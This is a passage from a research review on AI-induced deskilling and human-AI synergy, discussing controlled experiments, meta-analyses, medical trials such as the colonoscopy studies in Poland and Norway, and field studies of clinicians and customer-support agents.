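Time pressure is only one part of competitive pressure. Zhi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin each paid every participant in a group the same amount, and nobody in their experiments could win a prize by beating someone else or lose a job to a person who delegated more. Evidence on deadlines is also thin. Zhi and colleagues listed only three earlier experiments that varied time limits or the timing of access to AI. Only one of these varied the time available, and its participants had no AI. There is therefore almost no direct experimental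 evidence that rivals make people hand over more of their thinking or lose more skill.

An experimenter could test whether competition causes drift toward outsourcing by paying some participants a flat fee and others according to their rank, letting everyone choose how much to delegate to AI, and then testing them all without it. If competition does cause drift, the people paid by rank should delegate more and do worse on the unaided test. The result should also depend on how soon the prize comes, because a prize for today's output encourages people to delegate, but they have a reason to practice if the prize depends on a final round without AI.

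*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any ban on AI. The study uses practice records to look for signs that AI has replaced some of each user's practice. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for either of two international contests that ban AI.

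The paper's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI instead of practising and let through those who use it to support their practice. If so, competition can favour skill when the rules require people to show it unaided. But the records are not from an experiment, and a filter only selects people who already practise well, so the records don't show that the prospect of a contest makes anyone practise more. Most firms also don't compete under such rules, because customers judge a forecast by its quality and price and rarely ask who did the thinking.

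### Learners, short exposures and recovery

Nearly all of these experiments study people who are still learning. They can show that people who leave the work to an AI learn less from it, which corresponds to the learning term in the models. They provide very little evidence about the forgetting term. Researchers would have to follow already skilled people for months to measure that. An observational study of colonoscopy doctors was an attempt to do this outside the laboratory.

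The exposures are also brief. Liu and colleagues gave people AI for about ten minutes, Shen and Tamkin for about half an hour, and even the chess players had only twelve weeks. Small losses might add up over years of daily use, or people might learn when to stop asking AI for help. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions between students and an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions. That fits the experiments, but nobody assigned these students to use AI, and other things in their schooling may have changed too.

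The AI systems in the experiments mostly answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses of skill with AI agents, which carry out whole coding tasks by themselves, because people learn something from working out what to ask. In their recordings, developers reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before sending them. An agent that needs only one instruction would remove most of that thinking.

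Few experiments test whether people can make up the losses with later practice, although that determines how much the losses matter. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and Barcaui tested them only once. Barcaui could have asked the ChatGPT group to study without AI for another 2.6 hours, the time they had saved, and then tested everyone again. If the group had caught up, using ChatGPT would have delayed their learning without adding to their total study time, but if they had needed ten hours to catch up, it would have added more than seven.

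## Human-AI teams compared with AI alone: what the person still adds

The experiments on skill tested what people can still do without the AI. Under competition, the most important comparison is between the human-AI team and the AI alone, which measures what the person adds. Suppose a forecasting firm spends $60 on an analyst's time and $1 on computing for each forecast. If the AI alone forecasts as well as the two together, a rival can leave the analyst out and sell the same forecast for $60 less. Even if the analyst improves the forecast, customers will choose the rival if they value the improvement at less than $60.

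Many studies only compare people who have AI with people who don't. They measure *augmentation*, the team's improvement over the person alone, which a firm can use to decide whether to buy the AI. To decide whether to keep the person too, the firm needs to know whether there is *synergy*, meaning that the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. When the AI is stronger than the person, there is synergy only if the person improves on the AI's results.

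### The average of many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone (both differences are Hedges' *g*).

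The losses came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (an effect of −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the effect was +0.19. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with filling in routine details, which AI does well.

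Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues, whose work is among the 106 experiments, found both outcomes using the same design. In detecting fake hotel reviews, their AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and people with the AI were 69% accurate. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. The result depended on that judgement because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

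If this pattern is general, each improvement in AI moves some tasks from the bird group to the hotel-review group. But the experiments had little in common with coupled modelling. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session without practice or feedback on their answers, so they had almost no chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

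In 10 of the 74 papers, at least some participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The effect size for synergy was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may simply make advice more convincing unless people can find out how often the advice is wrong. But no study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Feedback can also be harder to learn from when it arrives months later, as it does for an analyst who forecasts summer demand.

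Most of the AI in those experiments could only classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The margins of error of the old and new figures overlap, so they don't show that teams have become worse relative to AI.

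The newer experiments did not clearly replicate one encouraging result from 2024. When people were stronger than the AI, adding the AI did not greatly improve on what people achieved alone. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better than other teams. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

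The new figure for synergy is less certain than the size of the review suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes months, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

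### Doctors with a better diagnostician at hand

Medicine has some of the most careful comparisons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders who did not know who had written each answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, although when a researcher gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored far higher than the doctors did.

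This result prompted Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, to test a different way for doctors and AI to work together. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 other doctors. Their customised GPT-4 gave its own diagnosis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and invited discussion. One group of doctors answered first, and the other had the AI's opinion from the start.

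| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first (average scores) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (average scores) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The redesign seems to have closed most of the gap. Both trials used versions of GPT-4, so a much better AI is unlikely to be the reason. The paper's abstract gives the score for the AI alone as 90% instead of 87%, but with either figure its lead over the teams could be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show that doctors made the AI's answers worse, nor does it suggest that they improved them.

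The AI-alone results also depended on doctors' work. Doctors had examined the patients, and other doctors had selected the cases and condensed them into a page of relevant facts. Much of a doctor's thinking goes into deciding what to ask and which symptoms to take seriously, and an AI given a finished summary doesn't have to do that work. If doctors add something in practice, they probably add some of it before the stage that these trials test.

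Later medical studies mostly agree. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical trials and other studies, found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. The rare-disease model in *RareLens* (2026) greatly improved doctors' performance, but doctors using it still did worse than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors, participants did better with GPT-4 than without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the doctors using GPT-4 also took longer, and that combining doctor and model gave no automatic advantage over the model alone.

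It is unclear why doctors leave so much good advice unused. Goh and colleagues suggest that they may have written poor prompts, while others suggest that they cling to their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

Radiology offers better evidence on this point. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. *Managing the Human Fallback* summarises their explanation that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and combined it wrongly with their own observations. Background information about the patient did help them, so they could use new information in a familiar form.

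A similar failure occurred when cardiologists read heart scans. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 scans with and without an AI. Half the scans showed a severely narrowed heart valve, and the AI identified all of these on its own. Yet the cardiologists did not diagnose the condition more often with its help, although they agreed with each other more, worked faster and referred more patients for further tests. One of the research team's affiliations is a company, Echo IQ, so an independent replication would be useful.

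### Why a person can make the AI's answer worse

In theory, a team should never do worse than its AI, because the person can always adopt the AI's answer. To see where this argument fails, suppose each answer is simply right or wrong. A person *rescues* an answer when she replaces a wrong one with a right one, and *spoils* it when she does the opposite. Her contribution is then

$$V(\text{person and AI}) - V(\text{AI}) = P(\text{rescue}) - P(\text{spoil})$$

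A person who always defers to the AI doesn't change its work, so her team matches the AI only by outsourcing all the thinking. The argument therefore shows only that a firm can pay for a person without harming the work. To add something, she must sometimes overrule the AI, which risks making the work worse.

Jan Kulveit replies to the argument that the occasions for overruling the AI are hard to recognise. A person's advice might be much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and there may be no way to identify the other 0.1%. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 forecasts, of which she could improve one and would spoil any other by changing it. Even if she spots that one, mistakenly overruling the AI on 1% of the rest would spoil about ten forecasts. If gains and losses are the same size, she adds value only if she makes no such mistakes.

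Real doctors are far from that extreme, but their choices follow the same logic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions first unaided and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. Doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But citations also made doctors who had been right easier to mislead. They resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

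These rates allow a rough test of whether the doctors should have made the final decision. Suppose that whenever a doctor and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The rates then imply that, with or without citations, the doctor's final answer is right more often than the AI's only if the AI is right in fewer than about 60% of the disagreements. If a doctor is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 87% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements, so patients would do better if the doctor always followed it.

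The calculation counts every error equally. If a doctor overrides the AI's correct diagnosis of a harmless rash but catches a heart attack the AI missed, the doctor's contribution comes out as zero, even though catching the heart attack matters much more to the patients.

### When different mistakes help

A person who forecasts less accurately than the AI can still improve the combined forecast if she makes different mistakes. If the two forecasts are averaged, neither has to judge when to trust the other. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when statistical methods like this combine independent human and AI judgements.

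Let $\sigma_A$ be the typical size of the AI's error, $\sigma_P$ the typical size of the person's, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If neither forecast is consistently too high or too low, giving the person some weight in the average improves the forecast whenever

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_P}$$

For example, if the AI's demand forecasts are typically off by 10%, the analyst's by 15%, and their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average is off by 8.3%. If a new version of the AI is off by 5%, the best average is off by 4.7%. The analyst is as accurate as before, but she now reduces the error by 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.7. Her forecasts also now help only if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is below one third, compared with two thirds before. As long as their errors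 are unrelated, she will always add some accuracy, but the improvement may become worth less than her time costs.

Forecasting is especially useful in this dispute because every forecast eventually gets a score. An AI has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a website where people predict world events. The win shows that an AI can outperform the people who entered, but they may still have had something to add. Measuring their contribution would require averaging the winning AI's forecasts with the crowd's, or with prices from a prediction market, and checking whether the average scored better than the AI alone. By the formula, this is possible even when the AI is better than every person. The analyst who telephones hotels has a good chance of improving on the AI's score this way, since the AI has no access to what she hears. Someone who reads the same news as the AI has a smaller chance.

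Conversation can destroy the independence that makes averaging work. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it leaned towards that answer anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tests this effect with 61 published cases and eight models. The AI's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 66% of runs without clinician input, and in 94% of runs when the AI had seen the clinician's reasoning.

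A doctor in that position may mistake the AI's repetition of her own view for a second opinion and become more confident, though neither she nor the AI has any new reason to be. Coupled modelling unavoidably makes their judgments less independent, but a team can limit this loss if the person and the AI each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

### Research questions without a known answer

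Nearly all the tests so far begin with a well-defined question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on much less well-defined ones, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing to produce its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result.

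The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, which proved too pessimistic. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents lacked judgement about which ideas deserved more work. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for the model. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats to the paper when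 they should have started again.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had no group in which a person worked with the agent, so it shows where AI alone fell short but not how much a person would have added. A person might rescue a failing project with a few remarks, for example by saying which objection is fatal. That would be coupled modelling, with a very high delegation share and a large human contribution.

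Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. They plan to test newer models on more papers. If the agents' judgement improves as their engineering did, this part of the human contribution may not last long.

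### Why checking gets harder as AI improves

In each of these fields, a person adds something only if she can find the AI's errors. Bainbridge's monitors lost this ability partly through lack of practice, but two models from management research suggest that it can weaken even in people who have kept their skills.

De Véricourt and Gürkan (2026) study a person who supervises an AI and tries to learn whether it is better than she is. *Verification bias* arises because her decisions affect what she finds out. Suppose an AI recommends a biopsy. If the doctor agrees, the laboratory result will soon show whether the AI was right. If she overrules it and sends the patient home, she may never know. Her experience is then a biased sample of the AI's work, and more years of it don't remove the bias. *Managing the Human Fallback* reports that such a supervisor may never learn whether the AI's judgement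 is better than her own. She can go on overruling a better AI or trusting a worse one. In the laboratory studies that Berger and colleagues describe, by contrast, experimenters could have shown people the right answers but mostly chose not to.

Bastani and Cachon (2025) find that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to check its work carefully can become so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI. As a simplified example, suppose that checking a forecast takes $5 worth of an analyst's effort. Her employer can't tell whether she has checked it, so he can reward her only when she catches an error. To make checking worth her effort, the reward has to be $25 per error if one forecast in five is wrong, but $1,000 if only one in two hundred is.

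The second employer doesn't pay more per forecast, since he pays the reward so rarely. But each error he prevents now costs him $1,000, so checking makes sense only if an error would cost him more than that. If a typical error costs $400, a rival that stops checking will earn more and will be right to stop. The problem arises when errors are rare but ruinous. A firm may go years without one, and in those years a careful firm differs from a careless one only in having higher costs. All three causes of drift then work together: the AI has improved, checking is tedious, and the firm that still pays for it is at a competitive disadvantage.

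A firm could try to keep its people thinking by showing them less of what the AI produces. Lu and Tomlin (2025) model a manager who does the same kind of task as our analyst and receives an AI's demand forecast. In their model, if the firm shows her the whole forecast, she may put in so little effort that the AI loses much of its value to the firm. The firm does best in the model when it shows her only part of the forecast.

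### How consultants share the work

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants tasks on both sides of a "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary of what AI does well. Inside the frontier, AI made the consultants more productive. Outside it, those who had AI did worse than those who didn't, because they followed its answer too closely. They had the skill to solve the problem alone, so the loss came from how they used the AI. People can't see the frontier while working on a task, so Kulveit's difficulty also arises in ordinary office work.

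Randazzo and colleagues described three styles in how consultants worked with the AI. *Cyborgs* worked with it at almost every step, questioning its answers and building on them. *Centaurs* divided the job, keeping the parts they wanted to control and giving the AI the rest. *Self-automators* handed over the whole problem and changed little of its answer.

Coupled modelling is closest to the cyborg style, which isn't necessarily the safest. A cyborg who argues with the AI all day may still adopt its view of the problem without noticing, while a centaur who does her own analysis can compare it with the AI's. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams that divided their work got better results, which gives the centaur style some support. Self-automators come close to full outsourcing, but competition can hardly explain why they did this and their colleagues didn't, since they all had the same AI and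 the same kind of task.

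## Workers followed on the job: medicine, customer support and self-reports

The doctors and consultants in those experiments worked with an AI for a few hours at most, on tasks that researchers had chosen. Few researchers have tested whether skill declines over months of ordinary use, which requires following people who already know their job and occasionally watching them work without the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that doctors lose skill through using AI in only one study, of endoscopists in Poland.

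### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Several companies sell AI that analyzes the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

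Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers could therefore compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

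The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The uncertainty range for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors kept using AI throughout the second period, when a little under half of their examinations were unaided. Korea JoongAng Daily wrongly describes them as returning to work without AI after three months.

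The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and about as many cancers (six before, eight after). Both are too rare for a modest change to show up in 1,443 examinations, but the drop in detection seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

The drop was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors. The men's drop could be chance. Based on these figures, the five women account for about two thirds of the decline. The two centres with the highest rates before the AI arrived also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which an exceptionally good quarter tends to be followed by an ordinary one. That would explain why the rate fell most at the best centres, but not why it fell at all four.

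### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists who had other reasons for an examination. The number of these examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Hurried doctors may search less carefully, and the records don't show how long each search took. But the new patients partly replaced screening patients, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of these examinations.

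The more serious worry is that the mix of patients changed. In the second period more of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. They could not adjust for the reason for the examination, which was missing from more than a third of the records. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the two periods fell in different seasons.

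The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the autumn. An analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight points, so with similar patients one would expect a figure well above 28.4%. If the winter patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both be low. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. The gap between the two figures could also be due to chance.

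If the loss was real, the doctors probably still had the knowledge they needed. They did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. In Caosun and Aral's model, delegating half the work for three months would lower a worker's skill by about 4% at their illustrative rate, but the doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI was marking polyps. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that he thought over-reliance was part of the cause. Doctors who have only stopped searching the edges of the picture might start again soon after losing the AI.

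### A trial that took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether a loss persists. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whereas the Polish study measured how often they found an adenoma, so their percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

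| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, with AI on other days | Unaided, after AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a loss of three or four points remains possible. The experienced doctors also found no more with the AI than without it, and some disliked its sound signals. They had little reason to rely on it, so they may have been unlikely to lose any skill.

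The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their combined rate was still higher after the AI was removed, mainly because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the examinations in the last phase. Almost none of the gain remained once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. They were also on average 17 months further into their careers by the last phase, and ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase.

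Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm in Poland may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital that gives up AI, but few employers plan to. A doctor who serves as the fallback usually has to step in when a system that everyone uses daily breaks down for an afternoon. She would then be working as the Polish doctors did on their days without AI, and if her attention took weeks to recover, that would be too late for her patients.

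Okumura and colleagues in Japan also followed unaided colonoscopies after their hospital introduced AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection held steady over three years, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. But doctors gain experience over three years whether or not they use AI, so the study can't show how good they would have become without it.

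### "Intuition rust" among cancer specialists

Before a cancer patient receives radiation, a team of specialists plans how to give the tumour a high dose while sparing the healthy organs around it. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed such teams for a year after a hospital system with five sites in North America introduced an AI that proposes a first plan. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers logged how staff used the AI, held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions where people thought aloud as they worked.

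According to the hospital's own figures, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. The researchers also saw people hand over more of the work to the AI. One dosimetrist used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. She said it was tempting just to accept a plan that came so fast and looked decent.

The evidence that anyone lost skill is much weaker, because it consists mostly of self-reports. A senior oncologist told the researchers that his intuition was "rusting" and that he was now less likely to sense at once when something in a difficult plan was off. A physicist said all the AI's suggestions had started to look right to him. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

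The closest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues give no times from before the AI and had no comparison group. The quotes are also hard to trace to speakers, because the paper quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14 while its list of participants ends at 12.

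Some participants may have got the idea that their skills were fading from the workshops themselves. After an oncologist warned about losing their instincts, others described near-misses that they had never connected with fading skill. They may have been right about the cause, or they may have been fitting old events to a new explanation. Partway through the year, the researchers added a display that showed which colleagues had changed a plan and why. Participants said it made them less likely to follow the AI blindly, but nobody measured whether it did.

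Ehsan and colleagues report some of the only direct testimony about pressure from hospital leaders. One administrator said the hospital's board wanted a 20% rise in productivity. When a physicist asked for time to practise by hand, another administrator wished him luck selling that "when we're 15% faster". Some people practised anyway, on their own initiative. One made a plan without the AI every week, and a physicist got his team to guess the AI's plan in advance, with a free coffee for the closest guess. Most of their colleagues did nothing similar. No rival hospital appears in the study, and the dosimetrist who stopped early gave convenience as the reason.

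### Customer support during outages

In customer support, AI seems to have left people more skilled. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of the agents an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which suggested replies during chats.

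Because agents got the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. After two months on the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

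These results don't show whether the agents learned anything, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the software stopped giving suggestions. Agents who had been using it still solved more problems than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for those who had used the software longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

An outage is a good test because agents don't choose it and can't prepare for it. But new agents also improve without AI, and those who follow its advice closely may be the ones who would learn fastest anyway. The outages show that agents didn't become helpless without the AI, and make it likely that at least some of their improvement came from it.

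The agents followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, and the share rose over the months, most of all among those who had ignored it at first. The best agents also followed it more often, although their customers were slightly less satisfied. Managers told the researchers that bonuses, mostly for speed and solved problems, made up between 20% and 40% of a typical agent's pay. This mild competitive pressure may have encouraged the best agents to accept suggestions because it was quicker. Without a comparison group on flat pay, nobody can tell whether they did so for the bonus, to save effort, or because they found the advice useful.

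The company trained the assistant on its best agents' conversations. If those agents now mostly send the assistant's suggestions, later versions will have fewer original answers to learn from. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same problem in their model, where people who rely on good advice add less to shared knowledge.

### Why the agents gained and the doctors did not

Many of the support agents were beginners, who have more to gain from an AI and fewer skills to lose, while the Polish doctors had decades of habits that could slip. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, though they compared only six people. In the Norwegian trial, however, the less experienced doctors improved with the AI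 but kept no clear benefit afterwards, so being a beginner is probably not enough to make the gains last.

The content of the AI's help may matter more. A suggested reply gives a customer support agent an example to learn from. If it prompts her to ask whether the caps lock key is on, she can ask the next customer the same thing without help. The suggestions came from the company's best agents, so most agents who read them saw something better than they would have written. Less skilled agents did start to write more like the skilled ones in their later conversations. A box around a polyp shows a doctor where that growth is, but not how a better colleague would have searched for it.

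The support agents also still decided what to send, and they ignored or rewrote most of the suggestions. When the system had too little data on a problem, it suggested nothing, so all the agents got regular, unplanned practice at handling unusual cases alone. The endoscopists still held the camera, but the AI took over part of the watching, which is the skill that the detection rate measures.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which one matters most. A company could find out by giving some new agents full replies to send and others only hints, then comparing their work during outages. The assistant was also much weaker than current AI. It could help with a chat, but the company still needed an agent to talk to the customer. Where an AI can deal with the customer by itself, the agent no longer reads its replies and so can't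 learn from them.

### What people say about their own skills

Many office workers believe that AI is eroding their abilities. A worker in Seoul told Korea JoongAng Daily that they have an AI grade their reports and revise them until the score reaches 95, and that they worry about whether they could still write a good one alone. Another felt that their ability to find problems was shrinking. Both may be right, but neither had tested this by working without the AI.

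Larger surveys have the same weakness. Ehsan and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of knowledge workers, in which people with more confidence in generative AI did less critical thinking. Trust may make people careless, or they may trust the AI with easy tasks that need little thought. Either way, the finding concerns how people work with the AI, not how well they would do without it. Similarly, asking doctors whether they fear losing skills measures their fear, which newspaper reports about the Polish study could raise without any change in what doctors can do.

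People find it hard to judge their own skill because they mostly see results they produced with AI and rarely see how the same work would have turned out without it. When Zhi and colleagues varied people's access to a chatbot, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely changed. Even speed is hard to judge. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them at least 20% faster.

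Endoscopists also aren't told which adenomas they have missed. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors did an average of about 34 unaided examinations each. With that many patients, a doctor would find adenomas in nearly ten at the old detection rate and in between seven and eight at the new one. This difference of about two patients in three months is smaller than the ordinary variation between quarters, so a doctor could lose a fifth of her detection rate without noticing.

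The standard people judge by can also shift. Once every suggestion had begun to look right to the physicist, he could no longer use his own sense of a good plan to check whether that sense had faded. The opposite mistake is just as possible. Someone who hasn't planned a treatment by hand for months may feel clumsy and conclude that the skill is gone, when a few days of practice would bring it back.

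### What a convincing field study would need

To tell deskilling from never-skilling, researchers would have to test the same people without AI repeatedly, starting before they first use it. The tests should continue for a year or more, because three months may be long enough to catch a lapse in attention but is probably too short to catch the slow forgetting assumed in the models. A final test some weeks after AI is withdrawn would show whether any loss is temporary. The Polish study included days without AI during the period of AI use, and the Norwegian trial included a withdrawal, but nobody has yet combined the two.

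The study would also need a comparison group that works through the same months without AI. If Budzyń and colleagues had included four more Polish centres without the system, those centres would have gone through the same suspension of screening and the same winter. A drop at all eight centres would have suggested that a change in the patients was the cause, while a drop only at the four with AI would have suggested that the AI was. The study should choose at random which centres get AI first, since the keenest might otherwise volunteer.

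Such a study would have to be large. By a standard calculation, it would need about 1,700 unaided examinations in each group, both before and after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point drop relative to a comparison group. The total of nearly 7,000 is almost five times as many as in the Polish study, and detecting a three-point drop would take about four times that total. Researchers could use fewer examinations if they also showed every doctor the same recordings, in which the researchers already knew where the polyps were. Differences between patients would then not affect the comparison, although doctors may watch more carefully when they know they are being tested.

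Performance is harder to measure in office work than in colonoscopy. A firm could still give its analysts the randomly chosen solo tasks that Huang and Vishnoi propose, keep some teams without AI for the first year, and compare everyone's forecasts with actual sales.

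## Usage and hiring records: how much thinking work is being handed over

Until someone runs such a study, the largest body of evidence is the records companies already keep. AI developers can see what people ask their systems to do, and payroll records show whom employers hire. These records cover millions of conversations and workers, enough to show whether people are handing more work to AI. But they contain no tests of unaided skill and rarely show why people delegated.

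### How Anthropic classifies conversations

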